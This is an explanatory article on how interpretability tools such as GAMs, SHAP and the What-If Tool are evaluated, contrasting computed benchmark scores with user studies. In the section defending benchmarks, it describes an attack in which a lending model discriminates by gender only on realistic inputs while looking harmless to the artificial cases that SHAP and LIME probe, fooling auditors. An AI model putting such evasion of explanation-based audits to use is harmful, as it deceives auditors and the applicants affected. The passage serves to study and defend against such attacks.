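# Evaluating Interpretability Tools with Their Users: What Usability Studies Show and What Benchmarks Miss

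## What interpretability tools show and how they are judged

An interpretability tool is software that shows people how a machine-learning model uses its inputs or what happens inside the model. Data scientists use such tools to debug models and to check them before anyone acts on their predictions, most urgently in fields like medicine, lending and criminal justice. Researchers generally evaluate the tools either by computing a benchmark score for the explanations, without involving users, or by studying people as they work with the tools.

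Suppose a data scientist has trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The tool draws a curve for age. The curve climbs through the twenties and thirties, as anyone would expect, except that at exactly 38 it shoots up. Perhaps people of 38 really did out-earn people of 37 and 39, though it is hard to think why. Or perhaps somebody filled in missing ages with the average age, which happens to be 38, and the missing ages belonged to high earners. The curve looks the same either way. It correctly displays what the model learned, and the data scientist has to go back to the records to find out why the model learned it. (In this case the data were at fault: Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted the spike to see who would catch it.)

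### Models that people can read directly

Some tools produce such plots by fitting a model simple enough to plot in full, while others compute an explanation for a model of any kind after it has been trained.

The generalized additive model, or GAM, is of the readable kind. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced it in 1987. Its prediction is a sum of separate curves, one per input feature:

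$$g(\mu) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x_j)$$

Here *μ* is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and the sum runs over the *n* features, each with a curve *f* that depends only on that feature. The link function *g* relates the expected outcome to the sum, and its form depends on the type of outcome. For a quantity such as a price, it changes nothing. For a yes-or-no outcome, it converts the probability of yes into log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. To predict a yes-or-no outcome, the software looks up the height of each curve at the person's values, adds the heights to β₀ and converts the total into a probability.

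Each feature's curve shows how much the feature adds to or subtracts from the prediction at each of its values. The amount is the same for everyone with that value, so a 38-year-old nurse and a 38-year-old lawyer get the same addition for age. Two details confuse readers. For a yes-or-no outcome, the vertical axis is in log-odds, not in probability or dollars. The software also usually shifts each curve so that its average over the dataset is zero, so a height of zero means an average contribution, not the absence of an effect.

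Microsoft's open-source package InterpretML includes a modern GAM, the Explainable Boosting Machine. According to *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), the algorithm builds each curve from many small decision trees. It trains on one feature at a time, in rotation and in very small steps, so that the order of the features does not matter. Trees can keep a jump one year wide, which the smooth curves mostly used in older GAMs would tend to blur. The algorithm can also add a few terms for pairs of features, which the tool plots as heatmaps.

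On data of this sort, readable models seem to predict almost as well as unreadable ones. On the census income data, the Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.928 on a measure of how reliably a model ranks true cases above false ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). It tied with LightGBM, a popular method that combines many decision trees into a model nobody can read, and beat plain logistic regression, which scored 0.907. The later *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) also describes the Explainable Boosting Machine's accuracy as comparable to that of the leading unreadable models.

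Curves of this kind have exposed real faults. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) plotted the risk of dying from pneumonia against heart rate. Very low and very high rates raised the risk, which makes medical sense. But between 38 and 125 beats a minute the curve was flat at 0.22, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.25, so a normal pulse appeared dangerous. The dataset had no patients in that range. For 91% of patients, those with normal readings, the heart rate was missing and had been recorded as zero, where the curve was at its lowest point, −0.04.

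Earlier users of the same data had not noticed the problem. Chen and colleagues argue that almost any model trained on these records would make the same mistake, but in most models it would be hidden. The case shows that the fault was visible in the curve, but not that a typical data scientist would see it, since the people who spotted it were specialists in this kind of model.

### Explanations computed afterwards

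SHAP is a feature attribution method and Python package. It gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the rule for computing these numbers from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

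Write *v(S)* for the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set *S*. With *F* for the set of all features, the attribution to feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature *i* is added to the features in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. So the formula gives the average change in output from adding *i*, taken over every order in which the features can be added one by one.

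For example, a model with two features, age and education, might have an expected output of 20 when neither is known, 30 when only age is known, 40 when only education is known, and 70 when both are known.

| Order | Age adds | Education adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then education | 30 − 20 = 10 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Education, then age | 70 − 40 = 30 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The Shapley rule gives age 20 and education 30, which add to the starting value of 20 to make the prediction, 70. But age does not add 20 in either order. Alone, age adds 10 and education adds 20, while together they add 50. The extra 20 comes from the combination, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between the two. A user who sees "age: +20" therefore cannot tell how much of it would remain for a person with less education. A GAM without pair terms avoids this problem because it has no combined effects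 to split.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions and a starting value add up to the model's prediction. An absent feature gets an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

The theorem determines how to divide the credit once the values *v(S)* are known, but computing those values is harder. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to average over plausible values for the unknown features, and a common shortcut is to treat the features as independent. Drawing ages at random for somebody with a doctorate will produce some people too young to have one, and the model's output for these unrealistic cases then enters the explanation. The number of sets also doubles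 with every feature, so the census data, with 14 features, have 16,384 sets. Practical versions of SHAP use sampling, regression or shortcuts for particular types of model. Unlike a GAM's curves, which are the model itself, a SHAP plot is a calculation about another model and can be wrong about it.

### From plots to dashboards

Both InterpretML and the SHAP package offer three types of plot. A global plot ranks features by their average impact across the dataset. A single-feature plot shows how a feature's contribution varies with its value. A single-prediction plot shows how much each feature contributed to one output, often as bars leading from the starting value to the prediction.

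Whether a user can discover the spike at age 38 depends on which plot is open. The single-feature plot shows it clearly. The global plot shows age as a single bar, perhaps a little longer than it should be. The single-prediction plot for a 38-year-old shows a long bar for age, but not that the bar would be much shorter for a 37-year-old.

All of these are static plots, and some questions need an experiment on the model. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model of who survived the *Titanic*, which predicts that a 37-year-old passenger would survive. Changing the passenger's age to 70 would not flip the prediction, because the passenger travelled first class, even though older passengers were less likely to survive. A user with only the plots has to reason this out, but a user with an interactive dashboard can type in 70 and run the model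 again.

Google's What-If Tool, an open-source dashboard, treats the model as a closed box and lets the user vary the inputs and watch the output. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) demonstrate it in *The What-If Tool* using census income data. In one example, a neural network gave a person a score of 0.336 for high income, and increasing that person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 raised the score to 0.991. The dashboard can also find the most similar person with the opposite prediction. In this case, the model predicted a high income for that person even though they had no capital gains.

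A third view, which plots the score over the whole range of one feature, explained this. It showed that the network associated small gains with low income, large gains with high income and zero with neither. About 90% of the people in the data had zero. No single view would have shown the user all of this. The dashboard also compares error rates between groups, for instance by sex and race together, and shows how those rates change when the user moves the threshold for a positive prediction.

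Wexler and colleagues also report that their tool helped a researcher at a large technology company find a bug that had gone undetected for some time. The researcher loaded a model already in production and saw that the plot for one feature was flat for every case, despite having expected that feature to matter a good deal. The bug had been keeping the feature from reaching the model. However, the tool's makers chose this example, and a case study cannot show how many other users would have seen the flat line and not investigated it.

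The makers at first also hoped to serve journalists, activists and civil society groups. After trials with various users, they narrowed their audience to people with some machine learning experience, because running the tool requires a trained model and a dataset. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes the What-If Tool as flexible but notes that integrating it takes programming skills. Development has slowed or stopped. The current release on the package index PyPI is version 1.8.1, which RepositoryStats, a site that tracks software projects, dates to October 2021.

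Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard is a broader product. It explains a model's overall behavior and its individual predictions, searches for subgroups in which the model often fails, and looks for the smallest input changes that would reverse a prediction. Users can also edit inputs freely. The dashboard handles only tabular data and displays at most 5,000 data points. Microsoft recommends it to people with very different knowledge, including data scientists, product managers, risk officers, and people who review models with regulators and auditors.

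### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evidence about explanations by who takes part in a study and what they do, and researchers still sort it in much the same way.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, or a shortened version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to include a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans help.

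*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task, so that laypeople can take part and the study costs less. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A computer scores the explanation on some formal property, such as how few features it contains or how closely it matches what drives the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or property being tested. They also allowed it for immature methods and where tests on people would be unethical.

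The age curve would get a perfect computed score for matching the model, because in a GAM the curve is part of the model. In forward simulation, a participant who reads the curve properly will predict a higher score for a 38-year-old and get full marks without questioning the data. Not questioning the data counts as a failure only when participants do the real task of deciding whether the model is fit to use.

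Most researchers do not test explanations with people. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, attribute this partly to cost and time. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched the Scopus database and scored 253 papers whose keywords suggested human participants. Papers with evidence from a human evaluation made up about 0.7% of the whole literature on explainable AI. *Position* (2026), a survey that used a language model to read the papers, found user studies in 11%, while 56% claimed to test how faithfully explanations match the model. It left out venues for human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The two counts cover different papers and apply different criteria, so they don't show a trend, but studies with people are a small minority in both.

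### Usability, and three things that all get called accuracy

Researchers who involve users still have to decide what to measure. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international standard for usability, defines it by three components. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the resources people use, such as time and effort, relative to the results they get. Satisfaction is how far people's responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. ISO confirmed the standard in 2023, and it is still current.

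A study that only asks people how they liked a tool covers one third of this definition. The data scientist who mistakes the spike at 38 for a fact about people may still be satisfied with the plot. Measuring only speed is no better, because efficiency depends on the results achieved as well as the time taken, so a fast wrong answer doesn't count as efficient.

The standard also treats usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product, so usability always refers to particular users with particular goals in a particular setting. Under this definition, a study can show that machine-learning engineers can use SHAP to find mislabelled data, but it cannot show that SHAP is usable in general, and its result does not carry over to risk officers.

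Effectiveness involves accuracy, and that word causes trouble, because papers on interpretability use it for three different quantities.

The first is the model's predictive accuracy, which compares the model's outputs with what happened in the world. The two income models in the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues scored 0.907 and 0.904 on test data, but these scores are not a measure of the plots. A model can also score well when its data are faulty. Chen and colleagues point out that the pneumonia model may go on predicting well as long as hospitals keep recording normal heart rates as zero.

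Correctness, also called faithfulness or fidelity, is how well an explanation matches the model. Lundberg and Lee use "local accuracy" for a weak form of correctness, which requires only that attributions add up to the prediction. In the example with age and education, attributions of 45 and 5 would meet this requirement just as well as 20 and 30.

User accuracy compares a person's answer with the correct one, which depends on the question. In the forward simulation test that Baer and colleagues ran, the correct answer was whatever the simulated AI had decided, so a participant in a test of this design earns a point for predicting a model's mistake. In a search for faulty data, the correct answer is in the records, and a participant can predict every output of the model and still fail to find it.

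## Do better benchmark scores lead to better human understanding?

Researchers who score explanations for correctness usually assume that a higher-scoring explanation, one that matches the model more closely, helps people understand the model better. A 2026 experiment, the most direct test of this assumption so far, supports it only in part. People learned more from perfect explanations than from poor ones, but making a poor explanation worse made almost no difference to what they learned. Fewer than half of the people who saw perfect explanations could predict the model reliably.

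### Deleting features

The most common test of an explanation's correctness needs only the model and the explanation. It removes features one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should drop sharply in the first few steps.

Say a model gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a wolf, and a heatmap ranks three regions of the picture by importance. Blacking out the regions in that order brings the probability down to 0.40, then 0.20, then 0.10. The deletion score is the area under the line that joins these four values, with a horizontal axis that runs from nothing removed (0) to everything removed (1):

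$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.90+0.40}{2}+\frac{0.40+0.20}{2}+\frac{0.20+0.10}{2}\right)\approx 0.37$$

A second heatmap ranks the same regions in reverse. The probability now falls from 0.90 to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, and the area is 0.67. The score is in effect an average of the model's remaining confidence, so a lower score is better, and the first heatmap has the lower score.

*xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for computer vision, lists deletion and insertion among the usual measures for saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that mattered to a model. Insertion starts from a degraded picture and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a large area under the output curve is good. Another variant, the degradation score, removes features once from most to least important and once in reverse, then averages the gap between the two outputs. For the first wolf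 heatmap, the gaps are 0.40, 0.50 and 0, which average 0.30.

These tests black out parts of a photograph, but models rarely see photographs like that. The output may fall because the picture looks strange, whether or not the missing region mattered. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) describes a remedy, which is to retrain the model on the masked pictures before measuring the drop. But the retrained model is no longer the one that the heatmap was meant to explain. The paper also notes that this test can give a very good score to a map that correctly identifies the unimportant regions but misorders the most important ones.

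What replaces the removed pixels also affects the score. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out that an explanation method that works by blacking out pixels has an advantage on a test that does the same. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this objection mathematically in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. Many scores are computed by making small artificial changes to a case and checking how well the explanation accounts for the model's response. LIME, a popular attribution method, builds its explanations by fitting a simple linear model to the responses to such changes. LIME gets the best possible score by construction under one choice of artificial changes and error measure, and SHAP, another attribution method, does under a different choice. Such scores therefore partly measure how closely a method's assumptions match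 those of the test.

### Checking against a known answer

In a localization test, the researcher leaves the input intact, marks the part that the model ought to be using, and measures how much of the explanation falls there. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the marked region. Intersection over union, a stricter measure, divides the area that the highlight and the marked region share by the total area they cover. If both are 30 time points long and they share 21, the overlap is 70% of each one, but the intersection over union is 21 ÷ 39, or 0.54.

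For photographs, the marked region is usually a box someone drew around the object, on the assumption that the model relies on the object. Colin and colleagues worked with a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the snow would fail the test because the snow is outside the box, while one that wrongly highlighted the animal's face would pass. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls it confirmation bias when people see the object highlighted, conclude that the model uses it, and accept a wrong explanation.

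Researchers can check an explanation of a simple linear model against the model's own weights, but the comparison is often crude. Rawal and colleagues examined six common scores that use only the order of the features, their signs, or which ones are near the top. On these scores, an explanation gets the same result whether the model's two weights are 0.99 and 0.01, where the second feature hardly matters, or 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as the first.

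Artificial data give a cleaner answer because the researcher plants the pattern that separates the classes. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found that deletion and localization tests often disagree on such data, though the tests should agree. The researchers built eight datasets of artificial time series, each with a pattern at a random position, and made the pattern stronger or longer in one class than in the other. They then trained two kinds of neural network and scored the heatmaps from three attribution methods. Localization scores were higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven datasets, while the deletion tests' degradation scores were higher for the other class in six. Within each dataset and class, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

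It isn't obvious which test is wrong. A network may recognize a pattern from its edge alone, in which case a heatmap that highlights just the edge is correct even though it misses most of the planted region. In the two datasets where the pattern was a sudden step that differed in height or length, both tests gave fairly low scores, and Baer, Grau and colleagues suspect that the attribution methods were picking out the points of change. Real data has no planted region to check against, so researchers can usually run only the deletion test.

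### Early comparisons with people

Starting in 2021, several groups tested whether either kind of score correlated with how well people performed. They scored heatmaps from existing methods by computer and gave the same heatmaps to participants.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 laypeople judged whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and some groups also saw a heatmap. Localization scores, which measure how well a heatmap picks out the object, correlated at most weakly with people's accuracy. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for the heatmap method Grad-CAM on photographs of everyday things, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on photographs of dog breeds and for a second method on both sets. People often answered correctly even when the heatmap largely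 missed the object.

This is weaker evidence against the scores than it looks, because participants did about as well with heatmaps unrelated to the model as with real ones. One group got heatmaps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture and doesn't use the classifier at all. On everyday photographs, including some that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, this group judged 72.1% of labels correctly, compared with 72.6% for the Grad-CAM group and 72.4% for the group with no heatmap. The task can't be measuring what people learn from explanations, since participants could check a label such as "parrot" by looking at the picture.

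Colin and colleagues used a task closer to understanding. Their 1,150 online participants studied five pictures, each shown with the model's label and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then predicted the model's label for seven new pictures. Each participant did this three times. They saw no heatmaps while predicting, because a heatmap can give away the label without teaching anyone how the model works.

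How much a method helped depended heavily on the pictures. With huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the model's decisions about 34% more accurately than those who had studied the pictures alone. With two families of leaves the gain was 10%, and with two species of fox Grad-CAM users did about 10% worse, though that difference was not statistically significant. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail there because they show which part of the picture the model uses but not which feature of that part matters. A highlighted ear, for example, doesn't show whether the model relied on the ear's width or its pointed tip.

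Better deletion scores did not go with better predictions; the relation was weak and, if anything, negative. On the husky and leaf datasets, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. The comparison covers only six methods, so one outlier could skew the result.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared heatmap methods on seven computed scores and tested them with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. The participants looked at heatmaps for twelve kinds of object and estimated how often the classifier got each kind right. Their estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, about 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Yet Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven scores, and Grad-CAM on only two.

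The scores were also inconsistent with one another. Deletion and insertion are both meant to measure correctness, but Guided Backpropagation ranked first of the three methods on deletion and last on insertion. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, which introduced a large benchmark of 17 explanation methods in 2024, warns that studies using only one or a few scores overlook such discrepancies.

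Kares and colleagues then checked whether, within each method, people made better estimates for the objects whose heatmaps had better scores. This was true of deletion scores for two of the three methods. Several other scores showed the opposite relation. For example, people made worse estimates for objects whose LIME heatmaps had better insertion scores. Each calculation compares only twelve kinds of object, which may have differed in many other ways, so the individual results deserve little weight.

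### Why comparing methods cannot settle the question

All three studies share a design problem, which is that the methods they compare differ in both correctness and appearance. Grad-CAM lays a smooth patch of color over part of the picture, Guided Backpropagation traces edges, and LIME cuts the picture into pieces and shows some of them. When people do better with Grad-CAM, it may be because its heatmaps are more correct or because a single patch is easier to read than many lines. A correlation between benchmark scores and human performance cannot separate these two effects.

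The confusion could even produce a negative relation between benchmark scores and understanding when correctness helps. Suppose a method earns a better deletion score by marking hundreds of scattered pixels that do drive the model's output. Its heatmaps are more correct but also harder to take in, and the added difficulty may outweigh the benefit of correctness. Colin and colleagues looked for this effect by using each heatmap's compressed file size as a rough measure of visual complexity. The simplest heatmaps were the most useful for the huskies and wolves, but the pattern was unclear for the leaves.

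Weak results may also come from insensitive tests. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) argues that true-or-false and multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses and miss a participant's second choice, so experiments can fail to detect a real benefit. The methods being compared also often have similar scores, and a study of explanations that are nearly equal in correctness is unlikely to show whether correctness matters.

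### Changing correctness and nothing else

The 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues dealt with these problems by using no real explanation methods and no real model. Each artificial curve was 200 points long and consisted of a random wiggle with one 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B) added at a random position. The wiggle had peaks and valleys of similar size throughout, so nobody could tell by eye which one determined the class. The simulated AI always classified a curve by the added peak or valley.

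A heatmap over the curve showed participants where to look. In the 100% condition, it covered the whole relevant stretch, with some noise and blur to resemble the output of a real attribution method. For the other conditions, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlight sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch, but the heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Even a perfect heatmap did not reveal the class, since participants still had to notice whether the curve rose or dipped there.

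The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps of only one quality. They predicted the AI's decision for 20 training curves, learning the actual decision after each prediction, and for 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would get half of the test curves right.

| Share of the true stretch highlighted | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Described the right rule |
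|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues decided that an accuracy loss of 0.10, or two more mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter. Compared with perfect heatmaps, accuracy was 0.146 lower at 70% and 0.165 lower at 55%, and both drops were statistically significant. Accuracy also fell significantly from 85% to 70%, by 0.081. From 70% to 55% it fell by only 0.019, and the data rule out a loss of 0.10 or more between those two levels.

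The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Users' accuracy was 0.066 lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. Slightly wrong heatmaps may therefore make no difference to users, or they may lead to about three more wrong answers in every 20. This uncertainty matters because Baer and colleagues think a difference like the one between 85% and 100% is plausible between real explanation methods.

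They interpret the results as showing a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors stop mattering. A simpler explanation for the flat part is that people at 70% were already within 0.05 of chance, so their scores had almost no room to fall. During training, only the group with perfect heatmaps rose clearly above chance, by the seventh curve. The 70% and 55% groups probably never found the rule, even though most of each highlight was still on the right stretch of the curve.

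People also learned unevenly, which the averages don't show. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness therefore reduced the number of people who succeeded, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

Twenty-eight people fell short of 16 even with perfect heatmaps, which is a problem for using correctness as a stand-in for understanding. The experiment cannot show why they fell short, but the participants' accounts give a hint. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups wrote only about the highlighted areas, not the shape of the curve underneath.

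Good predictions did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 23 people who did well with perfect heatmaps, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned what to do without being able to describe it, which is plausible with abstract curves. Others may have found a method that worked on these curves but would fail on different ones. With 85% heatmaps, the reverse also happened. Nine of the 17 people who named the right rule scored below 16.

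The experiment tests its main question well but covers little else. It used one kind of data and one simple rule, and it measured correctness as overlap, whereas most published scores come from deletion. The simulated AI always followed the right rule, so the experiment cannot show whether people would notice a model that had learned a wrong one. Every participant also saw some heatmap, so we cannot tell whether the 55% heatmaps were useless or did harm by drawing attention to the wrong place. Colin and colleagues had checked for such harm by giving one group heatmaps unrelated to the model. In two of the three tasks, this group made worse predictions than people who had seen no heatmaps.

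### The case for benchmarks

Despite these results, most papers rely on computed scores. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed studies mentioned only in the body of a paper, but even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be just 7%.

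Some of the 128 studies were also of little value. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously worse alternative. A careful benchmark is more informative than studies like these, and more informative than no test at all, which is often the alternative. Rawal and colleagues report that about a third of roughly 300 papers on new explanation methods offered only anecdotal evidence.

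People usually defend benchmarks as cheap and repeatable. A developer can run one after every change to a method, across many models and datasets, and another laboratory can run it again. Benchmarks save less money over user studies than it may appear. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at about $50, and Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £3 each, or £600 in all. But these were online volunteers doing short tasks. Doctors or data scientists cost far more and are harder to find, so recruiting a new group for every revision of the software is impractical.

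A better argument is that computed tests catch false explanations that people cannot. In 2017, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* reported an experiment in which 50 people used saliency maps to decide which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. In the 2026 experiment, 37% of the participants with 55% heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though as a group they could barely predict it. People in that position have no way to tell that the explanation is at fault.

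A computer can check things that a reader can't see. One check, which *xAI-CV* describes, is to scramble the model and see whether the saliency map changes. If it doesn't, the map cannot have been showing what the model learned. Another check uses data altered so that only known features can reveal the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) labelled reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Only the articles could reveal the label, and a model trained on these reviews got over 97% right.

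The test was whether the model's attention weights, which people often read as a sign of which words a model relies on, would highlight the articles. The articles received 8.6% of the weight and made up 7.9% of the words, so the weights were hardly better than chance at identifying them. A reader who saw other words highlighted in a review would probably have thought of a reason the model relied on them.

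Deliberate deception further strengthens the argument. Rawal and colleagues reproduced an attack that could, for example, let a company hide that its lending model decides by gender. SHAP and LIME examine a model by feeding it artificial cases, so the company can build a model that discriminates against realistic applicants but not when a case looks artificial. The explanation then lists a harmless feature as the most important, and an auditor who reads it sees nothing wrong.

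To detect this, Rawal and colleagues devised a score called AXE that uses only real cases. If an explanation ranks gender as the most important factor, AXE finds the people in the dataset most similar to the applicant in gender alone and checks whether the model's decisions for them predict its decision for the applicant. In ten tests on lending and criminal justice data, AXE always rated the true explanation above the false ones. On the first lending model, the true explanation scored 1.00 and the false one 0.68.

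Two standard scores that work by altering features did much worse, failing three and seven of the ten tests. On the same lending model, the score that failed three tests gave 0.148 to the false explanation and 0.032 to the true one. Both scores fail because, like SHAP and LIME, they test the model on artificial cases, so the same trick can fool them. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), shows that a choice between models with identical predictions can mislead both explanation methods and the scores meant to check them, though AXE again detected every case.

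AXE can also mislead, because it rewards any feature that predicts the model's decisions, even one that the model ignores but that tends to accompany a feature it uses. If most of a lender's part-time applicants are women, an explanation that cites part-time work could score well for a model that uses only gender. A low benchmark score can be a good reason to reject an explanation, provided that the benchmark does not share the assumptions of the method it tests, but a high score is a much weaker reason to expect that anyone will understand the model.

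## Watching data scientists use the tools

Suppose three data scientists look at the age curve with the spike at 38, and all approve the model. One never looked at that part of the curve. Another saw the spike and made up a reason for it. The third assumed the plotting software had a bug. All three would be marked wrong on a test, but each mistake needs a different remedy, and a researcher has to watch people work and listen to them to tell the mistakes apart.

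Contextual inquiry is a method for watching data scientists use the tools. In its original form, the researcher visits people at work, watches them do their own tasks, asks about what they are doing, and checks with them that the interpretation is right. Researchers studying interpretability tools tend to use a looser form, in which everyone gets the same dataset and model. This is less realistic, since nobody's product depends on the outcome, but the researcher knows what is wrong with the data and can see who finds it.

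### How talking and being watched change behavior

Participants often think aloud as they work. In the classic version they voice whatever is on their mind, and the researcher only reminds them to keep talking. In the relaxed version the researcher also asks for reasons, feelings, expectations or ideas for a better design. According to *Usability Testing*, an essay critical of common practice, many professionals seem to use the relaxed version.

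Sauro, Atkins and Lewis report in *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?* that evaluators who reviewed 153 videos found 36–50% more usability problems when users thought aloud than when they worked in silence.

Thinking aloud also changes what people do, and the relaxed version changes it more. Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen (2009), in *Scrutinising usability evaluation*, compared website users who worked in silence with users who thought aloud. The classic version did little except slow people down. The relaxed version also made them move around more within and between pages and raised their mental workload. A 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies, summarized in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, fits this pattern. Simply voicing thoughts did not affect people's performance, but having to explain them improved it.

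Estimates of how much thinking aloud slows people down vary. MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* reports that it adds about 20% to the time a task takes, and that people who think aloud rate their confidence and the ease of the task slightly lower. *I see an IC* (2024) found no significant difference in time between people who talked while solving puzzles about computer chips and people who described their thinking afterwards. One participant said that talking and making notes helped them keep track of their strategy, while another found it hard to talk and think at once.

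Asking data scientists to explain their thinking makes over-trust harder to study. Asking why they believe a plot invites them to doubt it, and nobody asks that when they work alone. Observers therefore probably see them being more careful than usual.

People may behave differently when they are watched. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where output rose among closely supervised workers in the 1920s and 1930s. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* covers 19 studies designed to measure it. Most found some effect, but they differ too much to show how large it is or what causes it. People may also give respectable answers because a researcher is listening, as *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* warns about physicians who diagnosed cases aloud.

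The same paper notes that people can report only the thoughts they pay attention to. A participant who says nothing about the spike at 38 may have missed it or dismissed it too quickly to be aware of doing so.

Observers make mistakes too. *Usability Testing* describes repeated findings that evaluators list substantially different problems after analyzing the same sessions, even when the evaluators are experienced and the problems are severe. Planting faults reduces this disagreement because it gives researchers a fixed list to check against.

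### Eleven data scientists and a faulty dataset

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, about what goes wrong in their daily work. Six problems kept coming up. Five concerned data, and the sixth was the difficulty of improving a model by looking at a handful of cases. The researchers then built all six problems into an exercise with the 1994 census income data.

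Eleven people from a large technology company took part, including machine-learning researchers, applied data scientists and interns. On average, they had spent two years in their current role. Each person got a printed tutorial and a notebook, a document that mixes runnable code with its results. The notebook contained the data, a trained model and one tool. Six people used InterpretML's GAM, and five used SHAP to explain a LightGBM model.

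After exploring on their own, participants answered ten questions. Four were about reading the plots, for example to find which features mattered most. The other six gave them a chance to notice the six problems.

| Problem | What participants met | Noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work on current data, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
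| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate types of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns, once as a category and once as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | A request to improve the model using explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

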